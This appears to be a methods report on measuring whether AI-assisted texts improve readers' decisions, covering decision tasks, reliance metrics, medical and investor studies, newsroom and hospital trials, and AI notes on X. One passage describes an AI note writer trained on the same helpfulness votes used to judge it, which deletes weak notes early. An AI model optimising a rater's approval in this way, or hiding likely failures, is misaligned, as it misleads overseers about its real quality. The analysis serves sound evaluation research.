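Chan and colleagues chose 119 Cochrane reviews to cover 12 health topics, based mainly on the leading causes of death in the US. Their 50 participants read 150 human summaries in total, so each review had little more than one reader on average in that setting. Spreading readers across many documents works well for estimating an average, but it can't show which reviews AI handles badly. August and colleagues drew ten papers at random from those that were popular on Reddit's science forum. These suited a study of what interests the public, but popular papers may be easier to summarize than most.

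Regulators are cautious about generalizing from one document to another. A company can't cite its record of clear medicine leaflets as evidence that a new one is clear. The European Commission may accept results from a similar leaflet, such as one for a medicine of the same class or with the same safety issues, but always requires a new consultation for a new active substance. The ministry could likewise apply results from its education reviews to other education reviews, but not to legal guidance.

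The ministry could choose its documents by listing the reviews it commissioned in the past three years, sorting them by subject and technical difficulty, and drawing some at random from each group. Writing two new versions of each would be expensive, as BIT's hours show. Using the published reviews as the human versions would save over half of that time, but an AI tool that searches the web might find them and copy from them. The ministry could probably afford eight short briefings on new questions, which would avoid that problem.

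## Measuring decisions and actions after reading

An official can understand the ministry's review, doubt exactly the right claims and still fund the wrong scheme. To find out whether a text improves decisions, researchers have to give readers a decision to make and score their choices.

### When understanding changes nothing

A text improves a decision only if it changes what somebody chooses. If most officials already plan to fund tutoring, a clearer review in favour of tutoring may raise their comprehension scores without changing what they fund. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the marginal value of AI information as what it adds to the decisions a person could already make. By this measure, a more accurate model may be no more useful to an expert if it improved only on things the expert already knows. But weak evidence can be very useful to someone who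 is already close to changing their decision.

Reading is also only one step towards a choice. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) separates four ways to fall short of an ideal decision-maker. People may start with wrong assumptions, misread the information, change their beliefs by the wrong amount, or choose an option that doesn't follow from their beliefs. A comprehension test mainly detects misreading. An official who knows that tutoring cut persistent absence from 10% to 8% may still be wrong about how many pupils in a district are persistently absent, or may choose tutoring because the ministry always has.

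### Building a decision task

Hullman and colleagues argue that researchers can call a choice a mistake only if participants had enough information to work out the best one. Participants need to know their options, what might turn out to be true, roughly how likely each possibility is, and how the researchers will score each outcome. Of 39 recent studies that found fault with people's AI-assisted decisions, only 10 met this standard in at least one of their conditions.

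The scoring rule can change the best answer. In an example from the same paper, participants decide whether to book a flight that may be delayed. Booking earns 50 cents if the flight is on time and loses $1 if it is late. Not booking loses 50 cents if the flight is on time and earns 80 cents if it is late. Under this rule, people should book only if the chance of delay is below about 36%. If both mistakes lost the same amount and both correct choices earned the same amount, the threshold would be 50%. Booking at a 40% chance of delay is therefore wrong under the first rule but right under the second, and a participant who never saw the rule has to guess which applies.

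In the ministry's task, an official could have £200,000 to spend in a district where 600 pupils are persistently absent. The options are tutoring, breakfast clubs, text messages to parents, or saving the money for next year, and the official knows the price of each. The goal is to get as many of the 600 as possible attending regularly again. Two specialists work out the best choice from the original studies, without looking at either version of the review, and drop any case on which they disagree.

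Stating the goal avoids Benk and Sokol's objection that many real decisions have no correct answer, but the study then can't show whether officials would have pursued a sensible goal without being given one.

Researchers should judge a reader's choice by what the reader could have known at the time, not by how things turned out. Carrying an umbrella after a forecast of heavy rain is sensible even if the day stays dry. Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, applied this idea to real portfolios by calculating how much expected return investors gave up by diversifying too little, given the risk they took, rather than counting whose shares went up. That loss fell by 0.43 percentage points on average after investors started using an AI assistant.

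Readers also need a reason to choose carefully. Hullman and colleagues recommend using the same rule to pay participants and to analyse their choices, because otherwise researchers reward one kind of behaviour and assess another. If officials are not allowed to accept bonuses, the ministry could ask them to defend their choice to a senior colleague.

The study should also record time, since a version that leads to equally good choices in half the time is an improvement. One task can collect many measures. In LeCompte's *Usefulness of AI Chatbots to Individual Investors*, participants read either raw transcripts or AI summaries of earnings calls from two similar firms. They predicted whether each firm's earnings would rise, stated their confidence, divided a hypothetical $1,000 between the two stocks and cash, and briefly explained their choice, while the researchers timed each step. The written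 reasons are useful because people sometimes pick the best option based on something the text never claimed. The ministry should also log whether readers check sources, as it would when measuring trust.

### Scoring choices by what they cost

Counting correct choices gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose a review recommends 20 small schemes, each based on one claim. Sixteen of the claims are true and four are false. Before reading the review, officials would have funded none of the schemes. Passing up a scheme that works costs the ministry £10,000 in lost benefits, and funding one that doesn't costs £50,000 in wasted money and staff time.

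loss = true claims ignored × £10,000 + false claims acted on × £50,000

A typical reader of each version makes these choices:

| | Human-only version | AI-assisted version |
|---|---|---|
| True claims acted on | 12 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| False claims acted on | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Correct choices | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Loss | £90,000 | £160,000 |

Readers of the AI-assisted version made more correct choices, but their choices cost £70,000 more. The total was £160,000, the same as for an official who never opened the review. That official would have missed all 16 good schemes and made only four correct choices out of 20.

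With these costs, an official should act on a claim only if it is more than 83% likely to be true (50 ÷ 60). An official who is 80% sure of every claim should therefore fund nothing without checking further, even if that confidence is well calibrated.

People can always dispute the cost figures, so researchers should fix them before seeing any results and then report how far they would have to change to reverse the ranking. Here the AI-assisted version does worse whenever funding a useless scheme costs more than 1.5 times as much as missing a good one. The ministry may not know whether the true ratio is three or eight, but it only needs to be confident that the ratio is above 1.5.

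### Comparing readers with the best use of the same information

A loss of £90,000 is hard to interpret without knowing how well anyone could have done. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) provide a scale for this in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. In their setup, a person makes a choice alone, then sees the AI's recommendation and decides which to follow. The researchers define the level of reliance as how often the person follows the AI when its recommendation differs from the person's initial choice.

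The rational baseline, at the bottom of the scale, is the result of always following the AI or never following it, whichever is better. The rational benchmark, at the top, is the result an ideal decision-maker would achieve by choosing case by case with the same information. The difference between them is the most that combining the person and the AI could add.

They then split a reader's shortfall into two parts by asking how well an ideal decision-maker would do if forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the reader did:

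reliance loss = (benchmark − best result at the reader's level of reliance) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (best result at the reader's level of reliance − reader's actual result) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

In the ministry's example, officials who follow every recommendation lose £200,000 and those who follow none lose £160,000, so the baseline is a loss of £160,000. If both versions link to the studies, and a perfect reader could use these to spot all four false claims, the benchmark is a loss of zero.

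| | Human-only version | AI-assisted version |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | 13 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Smallest possible loss when following that many | £30,000 | £100,000 |
| Actual loss | £90,000 | £160,000 |
| Reliance loss | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| Discrimination loss | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The ideal official would follow 16 recommendations. Readers of the human-only version followed too few and readers of the AI-assisted version followed too many, but following too many did far more harm. Failing to tell good recommendations from bad ones did exactly the same harm in both groups, so the whole gap between the versions comes from how often officials followed recommendations. A more cautious summary page might fix this.

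Guo, Wu and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments and found that the loss sometimes had a different source than the original researchers had assumed. In one experiment, people answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam, with AI advice. The original researchers suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. People did rely on it somewhat too often, but this caused very little of the loss. Most of the loss came from choosing the wrong questions on which to follow the AI, so telling people to trust it less would hardly have helped.

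Another experiment asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this that an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing by also considering people's opinions. Most groups would have done better by always following the AI. An experiment like this can't show much about combining human and AI judgement, and a trial calculation beforehand would have revealed the problem.

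In the remaining experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. They made better use of the information when they stated a probability than when they answered yes or no, which is a good reason to observe decisions directly even in a study that already measures readers' confidence in each claim.

Real investors can also be poor at picking which advice to take. Swedroe's *AI Meets DIY* describes a study of 4,535 portfolios that an AI adviser recommended to its customers in 2024. The customers invested in about a tenth of them, and those portfolios went on to earn less for the risk involved than the rest.

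The measure is harder to apply to a document than to a single recommendation. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that most earlier research dealt with models that predict a label, which people can accept or reject. An official reading a review, however, may accept its figures, reject its conclusion and ignore the rest. The benchmark is also difficult to calculate when every case involves a different text, because fitting the calculation to the observed cases overstates how well an ideal decision-maker would perform. Guo, Wu and colleagues therefore checked their conclusions with a more conservative estimate. The ministry can largely avoid both problems by building its cases around specific claims it has already checked.

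A later paper, *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), calculates how much an ideal decision-maker could still gain from each piece of available information, given what people chose. For example, if officials' choices hardly vary with trial size, the ministry could move trial sizes into the summary.

### Good medical answers and poor choices

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence that a good answer may not lead to a good decision, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 UK adults invented medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache. Participants chose among five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that had led to their choice. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and revised them until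 they agreed on the best action for each. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, as a control, whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the best action in 56.3%. Participants using those models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the best action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the best action about as often as these participants, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which works out to around 45% of cases.

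In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, well below their rate when tested alone, partly because users left out symptoms. The researchers read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them the user's first message was incomplete, and in nine of those the user never mentioned further symptoms. The models also made mistakes. Two users described nearly the same symptoms of a brain haemorrhage, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

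In roughly half of the conversations where a relevant condition came up, the user left it out of the final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33, of which 39% were correct, so they did only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

This second failure matters more for written analysis. A finished review doesn't depend on what an official types, but the official still has to recognize which of its points should determine the decision. The models gave people several possibilities and little help choosing between them, and a review that lists six promising schemes without ranking them may do the same.

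The figures are probably out of date, because Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and newer models may be better at asking for missing symptoms. Participants also received a flat £2.25, and none of them were ill. Someone with a terrible headache would probably read more carefully, or might panic. But weak motivation affected every group, so it doesn't easily explain why people with access to a model did no better than people without one.

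The scoring also counted every wrong action equally, though staying at home with a brain haemorrhage is far worse than calling an ambulance for a migraine. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the cases were, so a score weighted by consequences might have separated groups that look alike on the simple count.

Bean and colleagues also replaced the human participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients chose the right action in 57% of cases, and their results only weakly predicted which scenarios people would find hard. Simulated readers were similarly poor predictors of comprehension, so researchers shouldn't substitute them for human participants when measuring decisions either.

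### AI summaries and stock trading

Tony Cho, Allen Huang, Joseph Pacelli and Kristina Rennekamp used stock markets, where people make decisions with their own money, to study the AI summaries that appear above some Wall Street Journal articles. LeCompte's *Effects of AI-generated Financial News Summaries* describes the May 2026 revision of their paper, which covers 1,734 articles about 158 companies from July 2024 to June 2025. About a third of the articles had a summary. Those articles led to more trading and stronger market reactions, according to Ethier's *New Harvard Business School Research Takes Aim At Some Of AI’s Biggest* (2026).

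The paper also includes an experiment in which graduate business students were randomly assigned to read articles with or without a summary. Ethier reports that the summaries seemed to improve understanding and recall of the full article, contrary to the fear that they encourage skimming. They also drew attention to the points they highlighted.

Both parts compare an article with an AI summary to one without a summary, so they can't show whether AI summarizes better or worse than a journalist. Three bullet points by the reporter might have had the same effect. The summaries also weren't purely AI work. The Verge's *The Wall Street Journal is testing AI article summaries* reports that, during the test, the Journal told readers in a notice that an editor had checked each summary. Readers had to click an icon to see that notice, according to Futurism's *Who asked for this?*, so many may not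 have known that AI was involved.

The experiment is stronger evidence that summaries cause a change, because who saw one was random. In the market data, whatever led the Journal to summarize one article and not another could also have affected trading. For example, if big news was more likely to get a summary, it would have led to more trading anyway.

Higher trading volume also doesn't show that investors made better decisions, since every share bought is a share someone else sold. A larger price movement could mean that investors understood the news faster or that they overreacted to the highlighted points. One way to tell is to check whether the price drifts back over the following days. The ministry would face the same ambiguity if it counted how many officials changed their budgets after reading a review.

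### Persuasion and understanding

A change of opinion is easy to measure, but it does not by itself show that a text worked, as Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) show in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*. They gave 2,004 US adults a page of invented search results about raw milk, fluoride in water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had four results on benefits, four on harms and four neutral ones. Most participants also saw a 100-word summary by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to emphasize only the benefits or only the harms.

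Compared with people who saw no summary, those who read a summary about benefits became more favourable by 0.38 points on a six-point scale, and those who read one about harms became less favourable by 0.40. Everyone had the same search results, and the summaries added no new facts. The two groups moved in opposite directions, so at most one can have moved closer to what the evidence supports.

People's opinions also did not fully predict what they planned to do. The harm summaries lowered people's stated likelihood of consuming the product by 0.35 points, but the benefit summaries raised it by only 0.15, which could be due to chance. Trust ratings did not predict this difference either, because people trusted the two kinds of summary about equally.

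Xu and colleagues deliberately asked for one-sided summaries, so the experiment shows how a slanted summary can affect readers, but not how slanted real summaries are. They didn't test comprehension, and participants couldn't click on the results to check anything. People with a real question might have looked further.

Shopping decisions raise the same problem. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes an experiment in which 70 people read either product reviews or AI summaries of them. They said they would buy the product in 52% of cases after reading the original reviews and 84% after reading the summaries. The researchers had chosen reviews that were either very positive or very negative, so good summaries should have made people more likely to buy some products and less likely to buy others. The overall rate doesn't show whether the summaries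 had this effect. Tested separately, the AI summaries changed the sentiment of 26.5% of reviews, which suggests at least some of the increase was unjustified.

A text can also inform and persuade at the same time. *How AI-generated plain English changes investor interest in mutual funds* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study in which plain-English AI summaries of fund documents raised both investors' comprehension and their willingness to invest. Investors may have become more willing because they understood what the fund offered. But a clear description of a fund with high fees should make some investors less willing, and a rise in average willingness can't show whether it would.

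The ministry can separate the two by varying the evidence while keeping the tone the same. Half the readers of each version would read that the result comes from ten large trials, and the other half that it comes from one trial with 60 pupils. Suppose the weaker evidence lowers the share who would fund tutoring from 70% to 40% among readers of the human-only version, but only from 75% to 70% among readers of the AI-assisted one. The AI-assisted version is more persuasive in both cases, but its readers are almost as willing to fund tutoring on the basis of one small trial as on the basis of ten large ones.

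## Testing in real use

In most studies so far, researchers gave people a text and waited while they read it. An official at work may read one page between meetings, or never open the review. She may ask a colleague what it says, and the answer could correct a mistake in the text or add a new one. If an analyst wrote the review, she can also ask him how sure he was about a figure. An AI-only review has no author to ask, and a laboratory test would not measure the effect of losing that option.

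Trust also takes months to form. Suppose 5% of the claims in the ministry's memos are wrong, each memo contains 20 claims, and an official checks one claim in ten. After one memo she has checked two claims, and the chance that she has found an error is about 10%. After ten memos she has checked 20, and the chance is 64%. A study that lasts one afternoon measures the trust she arrives with, which may differ a lot from her trust at the end of the year.

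### Field designs and what goes wrong with them

A field trial compares versions of a text among people who are using it for their own purposes. The ministry could run one in several ways:

| Design | How it would work at the ministry | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Assign readers at random | The intranet shows each official one version of a review | Officials forward and discuss what they read |
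| Assign documents at random | A coin toss decides whether the analyst uses AI for each new review | The ministry publishes few reviews a year |
| Staggered introduction | Departments switch to AI-assisted reviews in random order, one a month | The AI model may change along the way |
| Test inside the service | Some officials get two questions when they close a review | Many will skip the questions |

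When officials who read different versions talk to each other, each group learns from the other's text and the measured difference shrinks. This is called spillover. The ministry can limit it by giving everyone in a team the same version, but people in one team tend to have similar scores, so each extra team member adds less information:

effective sample = officials ÷ (1 + (team size − 1) × intraclass correlation)

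The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between teams. With 400 officials in teams of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the trial is about as precise as one with 210 independent officials.

The human version can also contain AI-written text. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) classifies 9.1% of recent US newspaper articles as at least partly AI-written. A field trial that uses ordinary published articles as its human-only version may therefore be comparing AI text with a mix of human and AI text.

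Selective reading causes a less obvious problem. Suppose each version goes to 100 keen officials and 100 busy ones, and both versions teach a reader equally well. The AI-assisted version has a livelier title, so the busy officials open it too:

| | Human-only version | AI-assisted version |
|---|---|---|
| Keen officials | All open it and score 8 | All open it and score 8 |
| Busy officials | None open it and they score 5 | All open it and score 6 |
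| Average among those who opened it | 8 | 7 |
| Average among all 200 | 6.5 | 7 |

Among officials who opened the review, the AI-assisted version looks a full point worse only because weaker readers opened it. Comparing everyone who was sent a version gives the right answer. But that requires test scores from people who never opened the review, and they have the least reason to take the test.

A service that can't show two versions at once can introduce the new one in stages. It is simpler to switch everyone on the same day and compare results before and after. *Patient-Friendly Test Results and Patient-Initiated Messaging Among Adult Outpatients* used this simpler design at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, which added a new educational format for selected laboratory results to its patient portal on 7 August 2024. The study measured how many messages patients sent. Any other change that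 month could look like an effect of the format. If clinics had switched in random order, researchers could have compared those that had switched with those still waiting.

The model should also stay the same throughout the trial. The team behind the largest AI writer on X, discussed below, froze its code and models for four weeks in June 2026 to measure a stable system. If a ministry's rollout takes a year, its last department may get a much better model than its first.

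Outcomes that a service records automatically are often hard to interpret. A patient may send no message because the result was clear, or because she gave up on it. Later actions can be more informative. *Video and Infographic Messages From Primary Care Physicians and Influenza Vaccination Rates* reports a trial in which UCLA Health sent patients reminders through its portal and looked at who got vaccinated. UCLA Health did not tell patients about the study, so they had no reason to act differently because of it. But they had to click through an email, a login page and a questionnaire before they saw the video or infographic, so a weak effect could mean that few got that far. The trial did not involve AI text, but the same method would work for it.

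### Community Notes on X

The largest live comparison of AI and human factual writing so far appears to be on the social network X. Volunteers there write short notes, with sources, that add context to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Since September 2025, AI programs have also been able to propose notes, which X labels as AI-written and puts through the same rating process.

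In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) report on a program they ran from November 2025 to January 2026. The program searched for evidence with xAI's Grok 4 Fast, decided whether a post needed a fact-checking note, and wrote the note with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. It published 1,614 notes, and volunteers wrote 1,332 on the same set of posts. In total, 42,521 people rated the notes.

AI notes reached helpful status 13.07% of the time, compared with 18.02% for human notes. Excluding posts that had only an AI note barely changes the gap (13.3% against 18.0%).

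Timing explains much of it. X let AI programs see a post only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write as soon as they noticed it. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI note. Earlier notes collect more ratings, and the median was 51 for human notes and 22 for AI ones. X's algorithm pulls the score of a note with few ratings towards zero, roughly like this:

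score = average opinion × ratings ÷ (ratings + penalty)

Suppose the penalty is 10 and a note needs 0.40 to appear. Two equally good notes with an average opinion of 0.5 would score 0.42 with 51 ratings and 0.34 with 22. Only the first would appear. (The numbers are invented, and the real calculation also takes account of who the raters are.)

Li and Bakker adjusted for this in several ways. When they kept only AI and human notes written within an hour of each other on the same post, 21.58% of the AI notes and 22.79% of the human ones reached helpful status. Only 190 AI notes qualified, so the adjusted difference could plausibly be from 8 percentage points in favour of the human notes to 4 in favour of the AI notes. Li and Bakker also recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, a small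 but statistically significant difference.

Li and Bakker's primary analysis is more favourable to AI. It uses all 108,169 ratings, and AI notes did better among raters on the left, right and centre. For centrists, the advantage was about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. But raters choose which notes to rate, so different people may have rated the AI notes and the human notes, or the same people may have rated them in different moods. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, the two ratings were equal 71% of the time. The AI note did better in 15.8% of cases and the human note in 13.2%. If AI and human notes won by similar margins, the AI notes' average advantage was below 0.03.

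Another comparison used the platform's own scores and counted every post equally. The AI note scored higher 46% of the time, though these scores still include the penalty for few ratings. Together, the results suggest that raters found this program's notes about as good as the volunteers', and perhaps slightly better.

### Why later figures reverse the ranking

De, Slaughter and colleagues (June 2026) reported in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* that 14.1% of AI notes and 9.0% of human notes reached helpful status. Only 1.8% of collaborative notes, which Grok drafts and then revises in response to volunteers' ratings and suggestions, reached that status.

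| | Notes included | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker, all notes | One AI program and the volunteers on the same posts, November to January | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Li and Bakker, matched on time | The same, but written within an hour of each other | 21.6% | 22.8% |
| De and colleagues | All AI programs and all volunteers, February to early May | 14.1% | 9.0% |

The AI figure hardly differs between the first and last rows, while the human figure halves. That drop probably comes from which posts were counted, not from people becoming half as good at writing notes in a few months. Li and Bakker counted human notes only on posts that users had flagged and their program had also chosen. De and colleagues counted human notes on every post, including many that few people see. A note effectively needs ten ratings to reach helpful status, so a good note on one of those posts usually doesn't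 reach it.

X also screens its AI writers. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) explain in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that a program must first pass automated quality checks. X then sets each program's daily limit by its net success rate, which is its helpful notes minus its unhelpful ones, as a share of all its notes. A program with a rate of 10% may publish 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may publish 500. The most successful programs can therefore write most of the AI notes, which raises the AI average. Among the people who wrote notes in June 2026, only 3.5% met X's standard for a top writer.

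The 1.8% for collaborative notes seems to reflect a shortage of raters more than poor collaboration between people and AI. The notes had a median of only five raters, even counting everyone who rated any version, so at least half had almost no chance of reaching helpful status. About three quarters of the posts involved had no other note, which suggests that those posts were less visible or harder to check. De and colleagues also found that the final versions scored higher than the first drafts, so feedback seems to have improved the notes.

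If the 1.8% counts every version as a separate note, it also understates the share of posts that ended up with a helpful one. The 10,600 posts had 19,146 versions, or about 1.8 each, so that share could be as high as 3.3%, which is still far below the rates for the other two kinds.

### Growth, and a writer trained on the votes

In a September 2026 paper, Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, report that the number of helpful notes per day had risen by 86% since AI programs joined a year earlier. This is a before-and-after comparison, so the figure includes the effects of anything else that changed on X during the year.

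Other figures make it plausible that AI caused much of the growth. In June 2026, the company's own program, the Community Writer, wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that reached helpful status, though its notes received only 22% of the ratings. Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had only AI notes and 30% had only human ones. Miller and colleagues infer that where nobody added a human note, people were content with the AI note. But some volunteers might have written a note if the AI had not already done so. X could test this by barring AI programs from a random tenth of flagged posts and counting how many still get a helpful note.

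The Community Writer also shows how an outcome measure can lose its value. Its developers trained one of its two writing models on what volunteers had found helpful, and other models predict whether a draft will succeed. In the largest of X's post feeds, the program drafted notes for 76,787 posts and submitted them for 8,981. After a note is published, the program checks its ratings every minute and can delete it after as few as three ratings if it looks likely to fail.

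This saves volunteers' time, and a ministry could reasonably filter its own drafts in a similar way. But the program is now trained to win the same votes that its developers use to judge it. It may learn to write better notes, or notes that merely sound fair and well sourced, and developers can't tell which from a rise in votes. Deletion also removes notes before enough people can rate them unhelpful, so a low rate of unhelpful notes is weak evidence of the quality of what the program writes.

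### What a helpfulness vote leaves out

A "helpful" vote is a rating, and earlier sections showed that ratings are only loosely related to understanding. The raters are also unusual readers, since 83% of those who rated collaborative notes had earned the right to write notes themselves. Most people who see a note under a post never rate it, and nobody asks them what they understood from it.

The AI notes in Li and Bakker's study were longer than the human notes (36 words versus 27) and scored at a higher reading level (tenth grade versus seventh). Critical raters called the AI and human notes hard to understand about equally often (8.8% versus 9.5%). Neither the reading level nor these ratings measure whether someone scrolling past would learn that the post was false. Critical raters complained more often that AI notes were unnecessary (37% versus 26%), often because the program had taken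 a joke literally.

Votes can't show calibration either, because nobody asks raters how likely each claim in a note is to be true. Raters marked similar shares of AI and human notes as incorrect, but these ratings are readers' opinions rather than the results of fact-checking.

X does record what users do after seeing a note. Slaughter and colleagues, cited by Miller and colleagues, found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. None of the three papers on AI notes compares this effect for AI and human notes. When a post has a qualifying AI note and a qualifying human note, X could randomly choose which one each user sees, count reposts, and ask a small sample of users the next day whether the post's claim was true. This would measure comprehension and action, but the human notes would still come from volunteers, not professional fact-checkers.

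### A newsroom trial with journalists

Professional writers are the comparator in an experiment that Brottrager (2025), in *AI in the Newsroom*, registered with colleagues in August 2025. A regional newspaper randomly shows its readers articles by journalists, by AI, or by journalists and AI together, all based on the same scientific sources. The registration appears to divide readers by who wrote the headline and who wrote the article:

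| Headline | Article | Readers already on the site | Readers arriving from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalist | Journalist | 22% | 33.3% |
| Journalist | AI | 17% | 33.3% |
| Journalist | Journalist and AI | 17% | 33.3% |
| AI | AI | 22% | – |
| Journalist and AI | Journalist and AI | 22% | – |

This is a clever way to handle selective reading. If an AI headline attracts different people, reading time depends on who clicked as well as on the quality of the article. In the first three rows everyone sees a journalist's headline, so the same kinds of people should click, and a difference in reading time comes from the article. The last two rows show what would happen if the newspaper used AI for the whole piece.

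The main outcomes are clicks and reading time. The researchers plan for about 53,500 article views, enough to detect a change of 2% to 3% in reading time. However, the plan guarantees only about ten articles, a small sample. The trial runs until August 2027, and no results seem to be public yet.

Even when the results arrive, it will be hard to tell from them whether readers understood what they read. People may stay longer because an article interests them, because they have to read a paragraph twice, or because there is more to read. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) describes a live news search in which 10,922 readers received AI answers and 26,639 did not. The first group spent 6.4% more time on articles and 58.3% more on search pages, but their time per word of article text was similar, so the extra time on articles came with extra text.

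Clicks are also a poor measure of trust. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* reports on an experiment in which the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung showed randomly chosen readers how hard it is to tell real images from AI-generated ones. Their trust in news, including in the newspaper itself, fell by 0.1 standard deviations, but their daily visits rose by 2.5%, and they were slightly more likely to still subscribe after five months.

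Newspapers can question readers directly, but what they learn depends on what they ask. According to Leibniz-HBI's *What Can and Is AI Allowed to Do?*, the German outlet Correctiv showed its newsletter readers two texts, one by AI and one by its editor-in-chief, and gave them a week to guess which was which. Readers could not reliably tell, and neither could some of the editorial staff. Answers to two questions about the content would have been no harder to collect and would have shown whether readers learned more from one text than the other. The newsroom trial could still put such questions to a random sample of its readers.

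### Hospital trials with real patients

Hospitals can run trials with patients who have a real stake in the document they read. *Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication* (Hasani, Richter and colleagues, 2025) describes two such trials at a neurosurgery clinic in Dresden, each with a planned enrolment of 300 people. AI-INFOCARE is for outpatients about to discuss treatment, and AI-MEDTALK is for inpatients going home after surgery. In each trial, half the patients receive a plain-language summary of their referral or discharge document before they speak to the doctor, and the other half receive usual care. A system based on Anthropic's Claude writes each summary, and a person checks it against the original.

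The main outcome is how patients rate the conversation with their doctor. Patients also rate their understanding in answer to a single five-point question, and doctors rate how difficult the conversation was. The researchers measure everything straight after the consultation and plan no follow-up, so the trials can't show whether patients take the right tablets a week later. Hasani and colleagues expected to publish results in summer 2026, but none appear to be public so far.

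The other half get no plain-language version, so a positive result would not show that AI writes better summaries than a person. The same doctors may also see patients from both groups, and if patients with summaries ask better questions, doctors may start explaining those points to everyone. The paper discloses that one member of the research team is affiliated with the company that makes the system.

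*Effects of large language model-generated, patient-oriented discharge summaries on patient activation* (Rust, Frings and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller trial that has already finished. Researchers randomly gave 128 patients at a hospital in Wuppertal either the standard discharge summary or a version by GPT-4o that the treating doctor had reviewed. Patients with the AI version scored 9.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 15.1) on the Patient Activation Measure, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100.

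That is probably a worthwhile gain. *The minimal clinically important difference for the patient activation measure* cites an earlier estimate, from patients with kidney disease, that 5.4 points is the smallest difference that matters. But according to *Instruments for measuring self-management and self-care in geriatric patients*, the questions mainly concern how confident people are that they can do things such as follow through on treatment, so a higher score doesn't show that they understood what they read. A patient who has misread the dose may still be very confident of taking it. If a summary contains an error, higher activation could even do harm.

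Other trials with patients have similar gaps:

- For *Evaluating the impact of easy-to-understand patient letters after discharge*, researchers posted automatically generated letters to heart patients. These patients reported higher health literacy than those who had only the usual discharge letter, but this was again their own assessment.
- In Shanghai, AI-assisted communication before prostate cancer surgery reduced patients' anxiety and clinicians' workload, according to The ASCO Post's *LLM-Based Preoperative Patient Communications Alleviate Anxiety, Physician Workload*. Less anxiety is welcome if the patient has understood the risks, and worrying if the text played them down.
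- The registry entry for *Using Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Create Patient Friendly Discharge Summaries*, a trial at NYU Langone, lists 61 patients, some of whom receive GPT-4 instructions in addition to the usual papers. As in Dresden, the AI group simply gets more to read.

In a trial at the Technical University of Munich (Prucker et al., *Radiology*, 2025), cancer patients received AI-simplified reports of their own CT scans. The ASCO Post reports that the model had introduced clinically relevant errors. Such errors are more serious in real use than in a laboratory because patients may act on them. A doctor therefore has to review each text before the patient sees it, as in Wuppertal, so such a trial tests the AI and the reviewer together.

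### The missing combination

| Field study | Readers | Human text | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community Notes | Volunteer raters on X | Notes by other volunteers | Helpfulness votes |
| Newsroom trial | Newspaper readers | Articles by journalists | Clicks and reading time |
| Dresden trials | Patients | Usual care, with no plain-language version | Rating of the conversation |
| Wuppertal trial | Patients | Standard discharge summary | Self-reported activation |

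Only the newsroom trial compares AI with professional writing for the same audience, and it does not list comprehension among its main outcomes. Studies that tested comprehension of AI-written medical letters, such as the one by Bert and colleagues in Turin, used volunteers and an invented patient. The evidence on investors involves real money but does not show whether people understood an AI text better than a human one. None of these studies compares AI with professional work among real readers while measuring what they understood, whether their trust matched the text's reliability, and what they did afterwards.

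The ministry could run a small trial of this kind by commissioning eight short briefings over six months, each in a human-only and an AI-assisted version. Everyone in a team would get the AI-assisted version of the same four briefings and the human-only version of the other four. For half of the briefings, chosen at random, each official would receive two questions about the content and two claims to rate from 0% to 100%, even if they had not opened the document. If officials answered half of the resulting 1,600 requests, the ministry would have about 400 responses for each version, enough to measure a difference in correct answers to within about 6 percentage points at best. The estimate would be less precise because people within a team are similar and each official would answer more than once.

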